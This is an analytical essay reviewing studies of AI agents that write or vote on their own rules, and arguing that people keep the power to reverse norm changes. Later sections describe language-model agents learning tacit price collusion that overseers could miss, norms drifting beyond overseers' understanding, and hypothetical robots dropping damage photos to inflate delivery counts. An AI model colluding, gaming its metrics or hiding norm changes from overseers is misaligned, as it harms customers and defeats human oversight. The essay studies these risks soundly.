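In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) compared groups of AI agents that had no constitution, groups that wrote their own, and groups that had to follow one produced by an evolutionary search. The search used the method from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, which shares an author with the new study.

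Groups that write their own constitution start with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent can propose up to two amendments to add, change or repeal a rule. An amendment takes effect if more agents vote for it than against it. The researchers switched off an optional debate stage, so the agents vote on proposals without discussing them.

The researchers kept the earlier study's agent model, groups of six, elimination every ten turns and scoring formula. They ran each arrangement ten times in each of three games.

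In the first game, a version of the same grid world, agents scored 0.458 with the evolved rules, 0.319 with the voted rules and about 0.257 with no rules. In the second game, agents trade goods without knowing what the others need. All three arrangements scored between 0.419 and 0.438, too close to tell apart. Whether a trade is good depends on what the two traders need, so a general rule helps little.

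The third is a public goods game, a standard test of cooperation. Each player receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the surviving players, including any who put in nothing. With six players:

- If everyone contributes 10 tokens, the pool grows from 60 to 90 and each player gets 15.
- If everyone keeps everything, each player has 10.
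- If five contribute and one doesn't, the pool grows from 50 to 75. The contributors get 12.5 each, and the free-rider has 12.5 + 10 = 22.5.

A player who contributes a token gets back 0.25 of it (1.5 ÷ 6). Each player therefore gains by keeping tokens, although the group does best when everyone contributes. Players can also spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent takes 3 from the target.

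The evolved constitution for this game requires agents to contribute 10 tokens every round, announce that they will do so, and spend one token to punish a player who contributed less. In the first comparison it scored 0.472, against 0.376 for voted rules and 0.336 for no rules. The researchers had picked it for its results on the same ten random seeds, which inflates its score a little, but far too little to explain the gap.

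### When contributing destroys value

The researchers then ran another 90 public goods games, varying the multiplier but leaving the evolved constitution unchanged. With a multiplier of 0.75, contributing hurts the group as well as the contributor. If all players contribute everything, the pool shrinks from 60 tokens to 45, and each player gets 7.5 tokens instead of the 10 they could have kept.

At 1.5, the evolved rules again scored higher than the voted rules, 0.470 to 0.380. At 0.75, they scored lower, 0.477 to 0.536. They also did worse than having no constitution, because agents kept contributing everything as instructed.

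This reversal is weaker evidence about who should write rules than it seems. The voting agents could see the new multiplier, but the evolved rules came from a search at 1.5 that nobody repeated at 0.75. A new search would only have had to find the rule "contribute nothing". A designer who understood the game could have avoided the problem by telling agents to contribute only when the multiplier is above 1. The experiment shows the danger of leaving old rules in force after the incentives change. A constitution that agents voted for and then stopped revising would presumably have the same weakness.

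The scores are also hard to compare across multipliers. The score measures productivity by dividing the players' average wealth by what they would have if everyone always contributed everything, which is 15 tokens a round at a multiplier of 1.5 but only 7.5 at 0.75. This is why the evolved rules scored almost the same at both multipliers, although they left players with about half as much at 0.75.

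The published figures are enough to work out what players earned. Full contribution gives a productivity of 0.75 instead of 1, apparently because the average includes eliminated players, who stop earning. The six players last 10, 20, 30, 40, 40 and 40 rounds, an average of 30 out of 40. Two of the six always survive, which adds 0.1 to every score. The table gives each score, followed by the tokens a player earned per round while still in the game.

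| Multiplier | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules | If everyone kept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 (9.5 tokens) | 0.380 (11.3) | 0.470 (14.8) | 0.350 (10) |
| 1.0 | 0.422 (8.7) | 0.465 (9.7) | 0.475 (10.0) | 0.475 (10) |
| 0.75 | 0.513 (8.4) | 0.536 (8.8) | 0.477 (7.5) | 0.600 (10) |

The reversal also holds for tokens earned. At 0.75, voting groups earned 8.8 tokens a round and groups under the evolved rules earned 7.5. But groups with no constitution earned fewer tokens at 0.75 than at 1.5, even though their score rose by more than half.

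With a multiplier of 1, contributing only moves tokens between players, so they should average 10 a round however much they contribute, but groups with no constitution averaged 8.7. In this game, only punishment could have destroyed the rest, because it wipes out four tokens each time a player spends one. The appendix lists conflict, its measure of spending on punishment, as zero in every public goods run, but the scores include a deduction of exactly the size these losses would require.

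Subtracting the losses from punishment gives a rough estimate of how much agents contributed. Groups with no constitution sensibly cut their contributions from about 1.4 tokens a round at a multiplier of 1.5 to almost nothing at 0.75. Voting groups contributed about 3.5 tokens at both multipliers, so on this estimate they did not adjust their contributions, although Niranjani and colleagues conclude that the rules agents propose "track the underlying incentive structure". At 0.75, the voting groups did better than the groups with no constitution because they punished one another less, and better than the groups with evolved rules because they had never contributed very much.

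### Why did no group vote for punishment?

Niranjani and colleagues report that in the 30 voting runs of the main comparison, no agent proposed that agents should pay to punish one another. The evolved constitution has such a rule, and it is a strong deterrent if agents carry it out. At a multiplier of 1.5, a lone free-rider would earn 22.5 tokens, then lose 3 to punishment by each of the five others. That would leave it with 7.5, half what it would have earned by contributing.

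People seem more willing than AI agents to accept sanctions. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites experiments in which punishment by other players sustained cooperation, and in which people chose to move to groups with sanctions.

In the study by Niranjani and colleagues, 29 of the 30 groups adopted penalties. This casts doubt on their explanation that a self-governing group is reluctant to make rules that sanction its own members. One group in the public goods game ruled that players must contribute at least 1 per cent of their wealth each round and that any shortfall would be deducted automatically. Nothing in the simulation made the deduction. Agents were apparently quite willing to penalise one another, but wrote their rules as if some official would enforce them.

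The instructions may have encouraged this mistake. The prompt for the evolutionary search listed the punishment action and gave the scoring formula. The published prompt for proposing amendments includes neither, although agents had read about punishment in the game's instructions. The evidence is also limited, because only ten of the 30 runs were public goods games, the one game with a punishment action. Finding no such rule in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 26 per cent.

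It is also unclear whether punishment explains the evolved rules' success. Agents under those rules hardly ever punished anyone, because nearly everyone contributed 10 tokens. The threat of punishment may have led them to contribute, or they may simply have followed the first rule. Running the same constitution without its punishment rule would show which explanation is right.

Models may need the threat of punishment less than people do. Human players typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less over time, and punishment helps to prevent that decline. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that contributions from Qwen 2.5 models stayed level or rose over ten rounds. These were small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

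### Laws written as working code

Unenforced rules are much less of a problem in Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, because the agents write laws as programs that the simulation runs. Five agents fish in a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 fish a round, and an agent that falls short with no savings starves and leaves the game for good. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity.

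A full lake can therefore supply half its capacity every round. With a capacity of 100, agents can catch 50 fish, and the other 50 double back to 100. Five agents need only 35. With a capacity of 56, agents can catch 28, which feeds exactly four. If five agents take 35 fish from a full lake of 56, the remaining 21 grow to 42. After they take another 35, the remaining 7 grow to 14, enough for two agents.

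After fishing, the agents discuss the situation, and each can propose one law as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents and a shared treasury, or remove agents from the group. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the current state. If a proposal breaks a basic rule, such as by creating resources from nothing, the software returns it for up to two repairs. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of the immediate effects, but not the code. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round.

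Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba (Qwen) and Mistral, running each five times per setting. In each run, copies of a single model played all five agents. A run succeeds if the group lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves. Agents expelled under a law do not count as starved, so a group that expels four of its five members can still succeed.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
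|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Capacity falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Capacity falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to help when fish are plentiful, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The difference is nine runs out of 40. When Rehm matched runs with the same model and random seed, 12 pairs went better with laws and 3 went worse. If laws made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time (p = .035). But this was one of six such tests, and running more tests makes it more likely that one will look impressive by luck. A standard correction for this raises p to .211, which is not strong evidence.

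The effect also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time either way.

Under scarcity the laws made almost no difference. At a capacity of 56, a single run in 40 succeeded.

### Agents write removal laws and then reject them

A group of five with no reserves cannot keep all its members on 28 fish a round. The agents understood this and repeatedly proposed removing someone. Across all three settings, they made 2,171 valid proposals and passed about a quarter of them. Limits on catches passed 35 per cent of the time and welfare measures 23 per cent. Laws that would immediately remove someone made up 17 per cent of all proposals, but fewer than 2 per cent of these laws passed.

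Agents almost never wrote a name into these laws, but instead set general conditions, such as removing whoever had caught too little. Only the trial run showed them whom the law would remove, and many then voted against their own proposal. At a capacity of 56 and without extended reasoning, agents voted for the removal law they had proposed 66 per cent of the time when the trial run showed it would remove only others, and 19 per cent of the time when it showed they would be removed themselves.

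Self-interest explains only part of the result, because agents supported laws that would have spared them only 18 per cent of the time. They may have had good reason to withhold support, since the lake could feed four of the five agents, yet 91 of the 118 laws that named victims at this capacity would have removed at least two. Only one of those 91 passed, and its group became the only success in 40 runs. That law removed four agents, including its author, and three of the four voted for their own removal. The comments in its code describe a fair lottery, but the code ranks agents by how long they have been in the game.

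### A removal that happens later

A second kind of removal law removes agents only once the stock falls below some level. If the stock is still above that level, the trial run shows nobody leaving. Laws like this passed only 7 per cent of the time, but that was more than four times as often as laws with a named victim.

Rehm tested the difference directly with a law from one of the runs. It reduces catches when fish are scarce and suspends any agent that can't get enough to live on. In one version the law takes effect at once, and the preview shows which agent it would remove. In the other it takes effect only when the stock has fallen to 10, so the preview is empty. Voters approved the first version on 8.3 per cent of ballots and the second on 54.7 per cent.

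Those figures are shares of individual votes. A law needs three votes out of five, so the effect on which laws pass could be even larger. If five agents voted independently at these rates, the first version would pass about 0.5% of the time and the second about 60%. This is only an illustration, because copies of one model do not vote independently.

Rehm found good evidence against the obvious explanation that voters failed to notice the removal. The one-sentence summary mentioned the removal, and two thirds of the voters who saw the summary of the delayed version mentioned it when giving their reasons. When voters saw the full code instead, 80 per cent mentioned it. Showing the code lowered approval of both versions, to 4.2 and 35.4 per cent, but left a wide gap between them.

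A follow-up with 1,913 usable ballots separated the timing of the removal from the naming of the victim.

| Approval of the removal law | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal happens at once | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal happens later | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing affects approval more than naming the victim does. Naming has a large effect mainly when the victim is the voter. It cut approval of a delayed removal by 38.6 percentage points in that case, and by 5.5 points when the victim was someone else.

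Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more to these votes than the agents' ethical beliefs. The results on naming support this, because adding a name doesn't change what the law does. The results on timing are more ambiguous. A law that removes somebody if the stock ever falls to 10 may never remove anyone, so a voter who opposes removal except as a last resort could consistently accept it and reject a law that removes somebody today. In the live runs, agents passed 66 laws with delayed removals, and only 24 of them were in groups that later removed a member, compared with 28 of the 31 laws with immediate removals.

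The delayed law is still a poor law when the lake cannot feed every agent, because a stock of 10 fish is enough for only one. Early removals seem to have worked better. All seven groups that removed a member in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that made their first removal in round 6 or later (counting from round 0). These numbers are small, and the groups that acted early may have been better organised in other ways.

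The trial run can also miss faults in laws unrelated to removal, because it tests only the present state. One group passed a law to top up the savings of poor members, but the law's author had forgotten to deduct the money from the treasury. The law passed its trial because nobody was poor at the time. Because of this mistake, the software cancelled the payment whenever a member became poor.

### One note can change the vote

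Votes on removal also depended heavily on the instructions agents received. Rehm took a simple law that removes one agent, placed one of several notes above it, and collected 5,760 ballots. With no note, agents accepted their own removal 4 per cent of the time when fish were plentiful and 34 per cent of the time when the lake could feed only four. In the second case, a note about duty to the community raised acceptance to 91 per cent, and a note instructing agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5 per cent.

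Besides appealing to duty, the first note called the willingness to enact such removals a virtue and promised that sacrifice "will be rewarded at the end of the game". Rehm therefore treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. Even so, whoever writes the agents' prompts could largely decide how such a vote turns out without changing the law, the voting rule or the lake.

Notes about harm had less influence. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive reduced by 10 points their support for a law to remove another agent. Telling them that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning reduced it by 28 points. The law met none of these conditions, so the second note in effect told voters that it was illegal, while the first only made its harm clearer. The difference therefore does not show that these models care more about procedure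 than about death. Under every note, the agents said they saw a moral downside on more than 90 per cent of ballots, including many on which they voted for the removal.

### Reasoning, a single ruler and a treasury

Rehm also tried three changes to the setting with a capacity of 56, where just one run in 40 had succeeded.

Letting agents reason at length before they proposed and voted raised the number of successes to 11. The agents passed 62 per cent of the laws they proposed, up from 24 per cent, and 47 of 156 proposed removal laws, up from 5 of 147. All 11 successful groups removed members. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. The results may be compatible, because a player who contributes to a pool risks being exploited, while a law binds everyone. Even with reasoning, the agents' laws were not especially careful.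 Runs that lasted all 12 rounds ended with about two survivors on average, although the lake could feed four.

Letting one agent pass laws without a vote produced 6 successes, too few for Rehm to rule out luck. All 32 removal laws these rulers proposed took effect, so the vote cannot have been the only obstacle. The rulers passed fewer laws per run than ordinary majorities did and could not reason at length, so the experiment does not show what a more active or more thoughtful ruler would have achieved.

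A treasury of 100 units also produced 11 successes, but in ten of them all five agents stayed. Five agents need 35 fish a round and the lake yields 28, so 100 units can cover the shortfall of 7 for 14 rounds. Agents still had to pass laws to distribute the money. All the successes came from three models (Qwen 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3), and the other five failed every time.

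Rehm, not the agents, had filled this treasury before the first round. In the setting where capacity fell to 65, a group could in principle have fed all five members by conserving the early surplus while the lake was still nearly full. Only 2 of the 40 groups that could make laws got through that decline without anyone starving, the same number as among groups with no laws.

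## Why reduce human involvement in changing norms?

The agents in Rehm's fishery could pass a new law after every round, yet almost no group got through a shrinking lake without starvation. Changing conditions are nevertheless the main reason researchers give for letting agents change norms. Morris-Martin and colleagues hope that if agents help to revise the norms that affect them, norm change will need little or no direct human work. Their papers from 2020 and 2023, together with other research on runtime norm-making, supply an argument with four premises:

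1. Fixed norms stop fitting as the environment and the agents change.
2. People who revise norms from logs are slow and make mistakes.
3. Agents meet a problem before an outside observer sees it.
4. Agents' own goals deserve weight, and having a say may keep agents from leaving or breaking the rules.

Therefore, agents should start norm changes and largely carry them out, with little or no direct human work.

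### Norms go out of date, but agents plan around them

*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) gives an example of a norm that became unsuitable when traffic changed. Vehicles at a simulated junction took about 25,000 time steps to learn that east–west vehicles should stop when they were in conflict with others. After step 44,000 the researchers reversed the traffic pattern, and about 6,000 steps later the vehicles had switched to letting east–west vehicles go first. If a designer had built in the original norm, east–west vehicles would have kept stopping when they should have gone first.

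A system's purpose can also change, as Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*. If a highway operator that used to care only about travel time starts to care about emissions, the old speed limit may be too high even though traffic hasn't changed.

Designers can sometimes avoid having to change a norm, though, by writing the relevant condition into it from the start. "Give way to the busier road" might have still worked after the reversal at the junction. But this works only for changes the designer foresees, and Dell'Anna and colleagues argued in 2018 that designers often cannot foresee every state a system will reach.

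Stability also has value, as Morris-Martin and colleagues accept. They object to norms that stay fixed for longer than necessary. Suppose reversing the direction of aisle 7 would save 10 seconds per trip but send 30 robots already on their way on a two-minute detour each. The detours would add 3,600 seconds in total, so the reversal would save time overall only after 360 trips. If conditions change back after 200 trips, leaving the aisle alone would have been better. Niranjani and colleagues suggest a compromise in which agents start with rules from an evolutionary search and amend them as conditions change.

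### People are slow, but agents are not the only alternative

Morris-Martin and colleagues call manual revision of norms "tedious" and prone to error, because a designer has to spot problems in large text logs. This is plausible, but their experiments included no human reviewer, so the results do not show how much slower or less accurate a person would have been.

A central program can also change norms quickly, so even if people are slow, that alone is not a reason to give the work to the agents. The 2022 method from Dell'Anna and colleagues revises norms using labelled records of past behaviour, and avoids very long searches by accepting an imperfect fit. In a highway simulation, the revised norms were significantly more accurate than the originals. The vehicles took no part in the revision and had no information about its purpose.

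A program that reacts quickly has to act on little evidence. Users of Morales's program DESMON can adjust this trade-off between speed and evidence. Suppose one in ten trips through a junction normally involves a delay. If the program changes the norm whenever at least two of five trips are delayed, it will do so needlessly about 8 per cent of the time. If the threshold is at least eight of 20 trips, the figure falls to about 0.04 per cent, but the program then needs four times as many trips before it can respond to a real problem.

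### Noticing a problem is not the same as explaining it

An agent may recognise a problem "long before an external observer can", according to Morris-Martin and colleagues. But a robot stuck behind a spill can detect only that something has gone wrong, not whether the norm caused it.

The agents in the 2023 experiments always treated the norms as the problem. Morris-Martin and colleagues programmed them this way only to trigger revisions, but the same behaviour could do harm in a working system. A robot with a worn wheel might miss every delivery deadline and keep requesting longer ones. If the synthesiser acted on those requests, it could extend deadlines for the whole fleet even though the delays came from one robot's wheel.

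Some agents may also send misleading complaints. Morales notes that agents in an open system can be self-interested, faulty or malicious. This is one reason he leaves norm-making to a central program that monitors the agents without relying on their cooperation.

There are also problems that no agent encounters. In the highway simulation, part of the objective was to limit carbon dioxide emissions. A car trying to arrive on time loses nothing by emitting more, so it would have no reason to report the problem, and an outside monitor would notice it first.

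### What suits the agents may not suit other people

Morris-Martin and colleagues object that existing methods revise norms to serve the system's goals, even when this stops individual agents from reaching theirs. They see no reason to exclude the agents from revising norms, as long as a revision does not conflict with the system's goals. Letting agents ask for changes also gives them an alternative to leaving. Without that option, a delivery company whose robots lose an hour a day to a pointless rule may take them elsewhere or program them to ignore the rule.

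In that example, the goals that deserve weight are the company's. The company could also push for a change itself, though its robots may be better able to identify which rule wastes the hour.

The people affected by a norm, such as workers who share corridors with warehouse robots, may not own any agents. In the 2023 system, no synthesiser would represent them, so their objection would count only if somebody had built it into the system's goals or the final approver's list.

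The practical benefit is a good reason to let agents complain and propose norms, but a much weaker reason to let them decide, because an agent that gets a fair hearing may stay even when it doesn't get its way.

### Drafting, approving and reversing

"Less human involvement" can mean that people stop drafting norms, stop approving each change before it takes effect, or give up the power to reverse a change afterwards. The premises support these three options to very different degrees.

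| Premise | People draft less | People approve less | People cannot reverse changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms go out of date | Some support, if people cannot redraft in time | Some support, if conditions change faster than people can approve | Counts against it, because agents' norms go out of date too |
| People are slow and make mistakes | Strong support for automation, by agents or by a central program | Some support, depending on the cost of a bad change | Very little, because stopping a change can be quicker than designing one |
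| Agents meet problems first | Supports letting agents report problems and suggest norms | None | None |
| Agents' goals deserve weight | Supports letting agents propose norms | Little, especially if other people are affected | None |

The case for less drafting is the strongest. A person who never writes a norm can still read a proposal and refuse it.

The case for less approval depends on how much harm the delay does. Morris-Martin and colleagues also point out that a human approver and the system may understand the system's goals differently, and working out which is right could halt norm change. But such a disagreement could equally mean that the system is pursuing the wrong goal, which the approver is there to catch. Norm change can also stall without a human approver. Rehm's agents needed no human consent, and they still voted down most of the removal laws they had drafted.

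People can also approve limits instead of individual changes. Aave, a lending market on the Ethereum blockchain, caps how much users can supply and borrow. *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Activation*, a proposal on its governance forum, would let a program raise these caps without anyone reviewing each increase. The program could raise a cap by at most 30 per cent every three days, whereas the existing manual process can double it.

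Morris-Martin and colleagues' framework leaves room for a human approver, who could also guard against "runaway-loop revisions", in which the system keeps rewriting its own norms. They do not ask to remove people's power to reverse norm changes, and nothing in the argument for reducing human involvement supports removing it.

### When does delay cost more than a bad change?

Suppose companies' agents trade computing time, and a norm caps how much any one agent can reserve. The best cap depends on demand, which changes every hour. A committee of people that meets once a week can set only one cap for the whole week. Because that cap is usually a little too tight or too loose, traders lose an average of $100 an hour, or $100,000 over 1,000 hours (about six weeks).

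A program that resets the cap every hour avoids this loss while it works properly. But about once every 1,000 hours it develops a fault, which costs traders $5,000 an hour until somebody stops it. The program is still cheaper than the committee if

chance of a fault per hour × hourly cost of a fault × hours needed to stop it < hourly cost of delay

With these figures, 0.001 × $5,000 × hours must be less than $100, so people must be able to stop a fault within 20 hours. If they take two hours, faults cost $10,000 per 1,000 hours, a tenth of what the weekly cap costs. If only the weekly committee can stop the program, a fault lasts 84 hours on average and the cost rises to $420,000, even with the same program, error rate and market.

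The market could instead have a person approve each hourly change. If each check takes ten minutes and the person earns $60 an hour, it costs $10 in wages and about $17 in delay, or roughly $27,000 per 1,000 hours. When people can stop a fault in two hours, even a perfect reviewer would save only $10,000, so the checks aren't worth the cost. When stopping a fault takes 84 hours, a reviewer who catches just one fault in ten saves $42,000 and is worth paying for. A quick way to reverse changes can therefore justify less human approval.

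Suppose instead that each fault does all its damage, $200,000, in the first minute. Reversing it quickly no longer helps, and the program costs twice as much as the committee. With hourly approval, the program would cost less than the committee only if the reviewer caught nearly two thirds of the faults. An automated test before each change might catch as many for less.

### Mistakes in two real lending markets

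Lending markets that run as software have rules written in code, and some let programs change the settings, though these markets are not societies of AI agents. Borrowers on Aave put up tokens as security for their loans. If the recorded value of the security falls too low, outsiders can repay the debt and take the security at a discount.

On 10 March 2026, a newly installed program made its first change to a rule that limits the recorded value of one token. The rule stores an exchange rate and a date, and the program tried to update both. But the software lets the stored rate rise by only 3 per cent every three days, so the rate could not rise enough to match the new date, and the token's recorded value fell by about 2.85 per cent. According to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026), outsiders took the collateral of 34 accounts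 and gained about 499 ETH, the currency of Ethereum. That was about $1 million at the price implied by Live Bitcoin News (2026). The $26 million in the headline is much larger because most of the collateral went towards paying off the borrowers' debts.

LlamaRisk, which monitors risk on Aave, reports in its *Post-Mortem* (2026) that its staff noticed the unusual activity within minutes. People then corrected the settings by hand. This quick response could not undo the sales, and Aave had to arrange compensation. LlamaRisk argues that a simulation before the change would have caught the error, since the same inputs would have produced it every time.

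Chaos Labs replied in its own *Post-Mortem* that its systems had made thousands of earlier changes without incident. If so, bad changes are rare, and having a human check every one might not be worthwhile. But the record of older programs is weak evidence of how a new program will handle its first change. LlamaRisk also disputes how well the older programs worked, reporting that in February 2026 one of them lowered a setting during market stress when it should have raised it, and kept it below its published minimum for more than 125 hours.

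Compound, another lending market, had the opposite problem in 2021. Holders of its token approved an update by 729,781 votes to 0 (Compound, 2021) without catching a bug in the code. *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (Morris, 2021) reported the first losses two days after the update took effect. Founder Robert Leshner said there were no controls for switching off the payments, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Any fix had to go through a process that took at least seven days. By that Sunday, the total had reached about $160 million, BNN Bloomberg reported.

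The company had given up direct control on purpose. According to Blockworks, it wanted to stop being the main decision-maker, and the delay was meant to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through. This is a better argument for limiting the power to reverse than any based on changing environments, because people may not trust a market whose operator can rewrite the rules overnight. A power that could only pause payments would have kept most of that protection, but a pause would have broken several outside services that relied on claiming the payments. One of Compound's users proposed a temporary pause, then withdrew it after the vote for that reason.

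## How can norms made by agents weaken human oversight?

The power to reverse norm changes helps only if people notice them. Compound's users soon noticed that their market was overpaying, because the payments were public. A norm that agents develop among themselves may give no such signal. To oversee a group of agents, people need to know which norms it follows, understand them and be able to change them. Agent-made norms can make all three harder. Researchers have measured some of these problems in simulations, but others are still mostly predictions.

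### High prices that nobody agreed on

The best evidence comes from simulated markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. The programs competed over many rounds and could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returning to the high price. The result held when the researchers varied the number of sellers, their costs and demand.

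Some economists doubted that this mattered outside the laboratory, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can exploit it. Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two language models in charge of competing firms for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation, retaliation or the fact that its rival was also a program.

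Each firm pays 1 to make a unit. Firm 1 sells

100 × A ÷ (A + B + 1) units, where A = e^((2 − firm 1's price) ÷ 0.25)

and B is the same expression with firm 2's price. A price cut therefore raises a firm's own sales and lowers its rival's. The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is what one owner of both firms would charge.

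| | Price | Profit per firm, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| Two GPT-5.2 agents, average | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 |

The agents' average price was 22 per cent above the competitive one. The median price was lower, at 1.72, so some runs with unusually high prices pulled up the average. Fish and colleagues ran this test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. Their main experiment, two years earlier, used GPT-4 and also produced prices above the competitive level.

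The demand formula shows why a high price can last. If both firms charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns about 41 in that round instead of 34, and its rival's profit falls to about 20. If the rival responds and both end up at 1.47, each earns 22 from then on. The firm that cut its price gains about 7 once, then earns over 11 less in every later round. The GPT-4 agents behaved roughly in line with this reasoning. When one lowered its price, the other tended to lower its own, and the effect faded over several rounds. Because each agent's price depended on how it expected the other to react, the high price was a convention and not just a habit they happened to share.

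An overseer at one of the firms could easily miss the collusion. The instructions look harmless, and small differences in wording had large effects. One version told agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability". Another stated that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to high prices, but prices were higher under the first, with profits close to the monopoly level. Testing an agent alone would not help either, because when GPT-4 was the only seller, it found the most profitable price, which is what a firm would want. When asked directly whether it would lead a seller to collude, GPT-4 answered that it would not.

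The agents' notes contained only a little evidence. About one in 370 sentences in their plans (239 of 88,419) mentioned a price war, and most of those were about avoiding one. To test their effect, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars and reran the round. The agent's price rose by 0.039 on average. Worry about price wars therefore had a small but real effect, and an overseer who searched the notes for it would have found only part of the explanation.

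### Who is responsible for the going price?

Baronchelli explains the problem with a distinction from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. When one person authorises another to act, the person who gave the authority is the "author" of the act and is bound by it. A firm that lets an agent set its prices is therefore the author of each price the agent sets. But no firm authorised the general price level that the agents settle on, so that level has no author. The same is true of the names that groups settle on in the naming game, where a group can favour a name even though no single agent shows that preference.

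Companies may still be held responsible. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned them in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A regulator could also look at the whole market, where high prices are easier to see than in any one firm's records. But it would have to know the competitive price. Researchers can calculate that price from the formula in the simulation, whereas a regulator would have to estimate a real market's costs and demand. High prices can also have innocent causes.

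The people closest to the agents also have little reason to complain, since the firms earn more. Even someone who loses out may not realise it. Baronchelli describes Project Deal, a week-long market in December 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 of the company's employees. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. People with weaker agents did worse overall, but they could not see the deals they might otherwise have got, and they rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as everyone else did.

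These results do not show how common learned collusion is outside simulations. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated market leaves out many real-world complications. They cite research showing that profit margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but the programs could have raised margins without learning to respond to one another, for example by predicting demand better.

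### When a word no longer means what the overseer thinks

Agents can also change a norm without changing its text. Suppose a warehouse rule allows robots to enter aisle 7 only when it is clear, and the engineer who wrote it meant that nobody is in the aisle. The robots tell each other which aisles are clear. Because empty robots back out anyway, some robots start to report an aisle as clear when only an empty robot is in it. Later they report an aisle as clear whenever everything in it can move out of the way, even if that includes people. The rule's wording is the same, but it no longer keeps robots out of the aisle when someone is in it.

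Regular reviews could miss such a change if it happens slowly. Suppose that every month the robots' use of "clear" stops matching the engineer's meaning in 3 per cent of the cases where it still did. A reviewer who compares each month with the one before would see almost no difference, but after two years only 48 per cent of cases would still match (0.97²⁴). Comparing current usage with the original definition would reveal the problem much sooner.

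*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists communication "that drifts beyond human legibility" and oversight that "saturates", with problems arising faster than people can intervene, among the ways these systems can fail. Both are plausible, but there is little experimental evidence for drift in meaning. Groups playing the naming game can adopt and abandon words without instructions, but their words stood for nothing, so the game cannot show whether a meaningful word would drift.

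Language-model agents are likely to drift less than this example suggests, because they learned their words from human writing. An agent that starts with an empty memory will probably go back to the ordinary meaning of "clear". A new meaning lasts only if something preserves it, such as shared notes, a long message history or further training on the agents' own conversations. Systems that keep such records are more prone to drift, but people can also use the records to trace the change.

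Specialised language isn't necessarily a problem. Pilots and surgeons use terms that outsiders don't understand, and their work would probably be less safe without them. The danger is greatest when a familiar word takes on a new meaning, because an overseer who meets an unknown term at least knows to ask about it.

### Rules that keep changing

Even if people understand every rule, agents may change the rules too often for anyone to keep up. To show how quickly automated reactions can get out of hand, Baronchelli gives the example of two Amazon booksellers whose programs set prices by tracking each other. In April 2011, a biology textbook ended up on sale for more than $23 million. Suppose one program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival, and the other always charges 25 per cent more. Each rule is simple and might look reasonable to the program's owner, but together they multiply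 the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, every cycle. A $50 book then costs about $22 million after 61 cycles.

The booksellers' case is only an analogy for unstable norms, because their prices changed but their rules did not. But agents that revise rules in response to one another's revisions could get into a similar loop. Robots delayed in aisle 7 might vote to close it to empty robots. The empty robots would then crowd into aisle 8, and the robots delayed there might vote to close that aisle and reopen aisle 7. If the agents made one such change every hour, the rules would change 24 times a day and end up where they started, so an overseer who checked them only once each morning would find no difference.

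Morris-Martin and colleagues had their final approver check for instability to catch this kind of loop. Experiments so far provide little evidence that such loops are common. IRON usually settled on a stable set of norms, and the agents in Rehm's fishery, if anything, changed their laws too little. But in each system, a single group of agents or a central program made the rules. Loops seem more likely where several groups make rules that affect one another, which those experiments did not test.

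### Stable rules that serve the wrong purpose

A stable norm can also work against the purpose of the system. Suppose warehouse robots earn credit for each delivery, and they agree to stop photographing damaged parcels because it takes 20 seconds. Deliveries, the supervisor's main measure, go up, but weeks later the company cannot show who damaged a parcel. This can happen without any robot intending to deceive anyone, as long as the robots get credit for deliveries and not for photographs.

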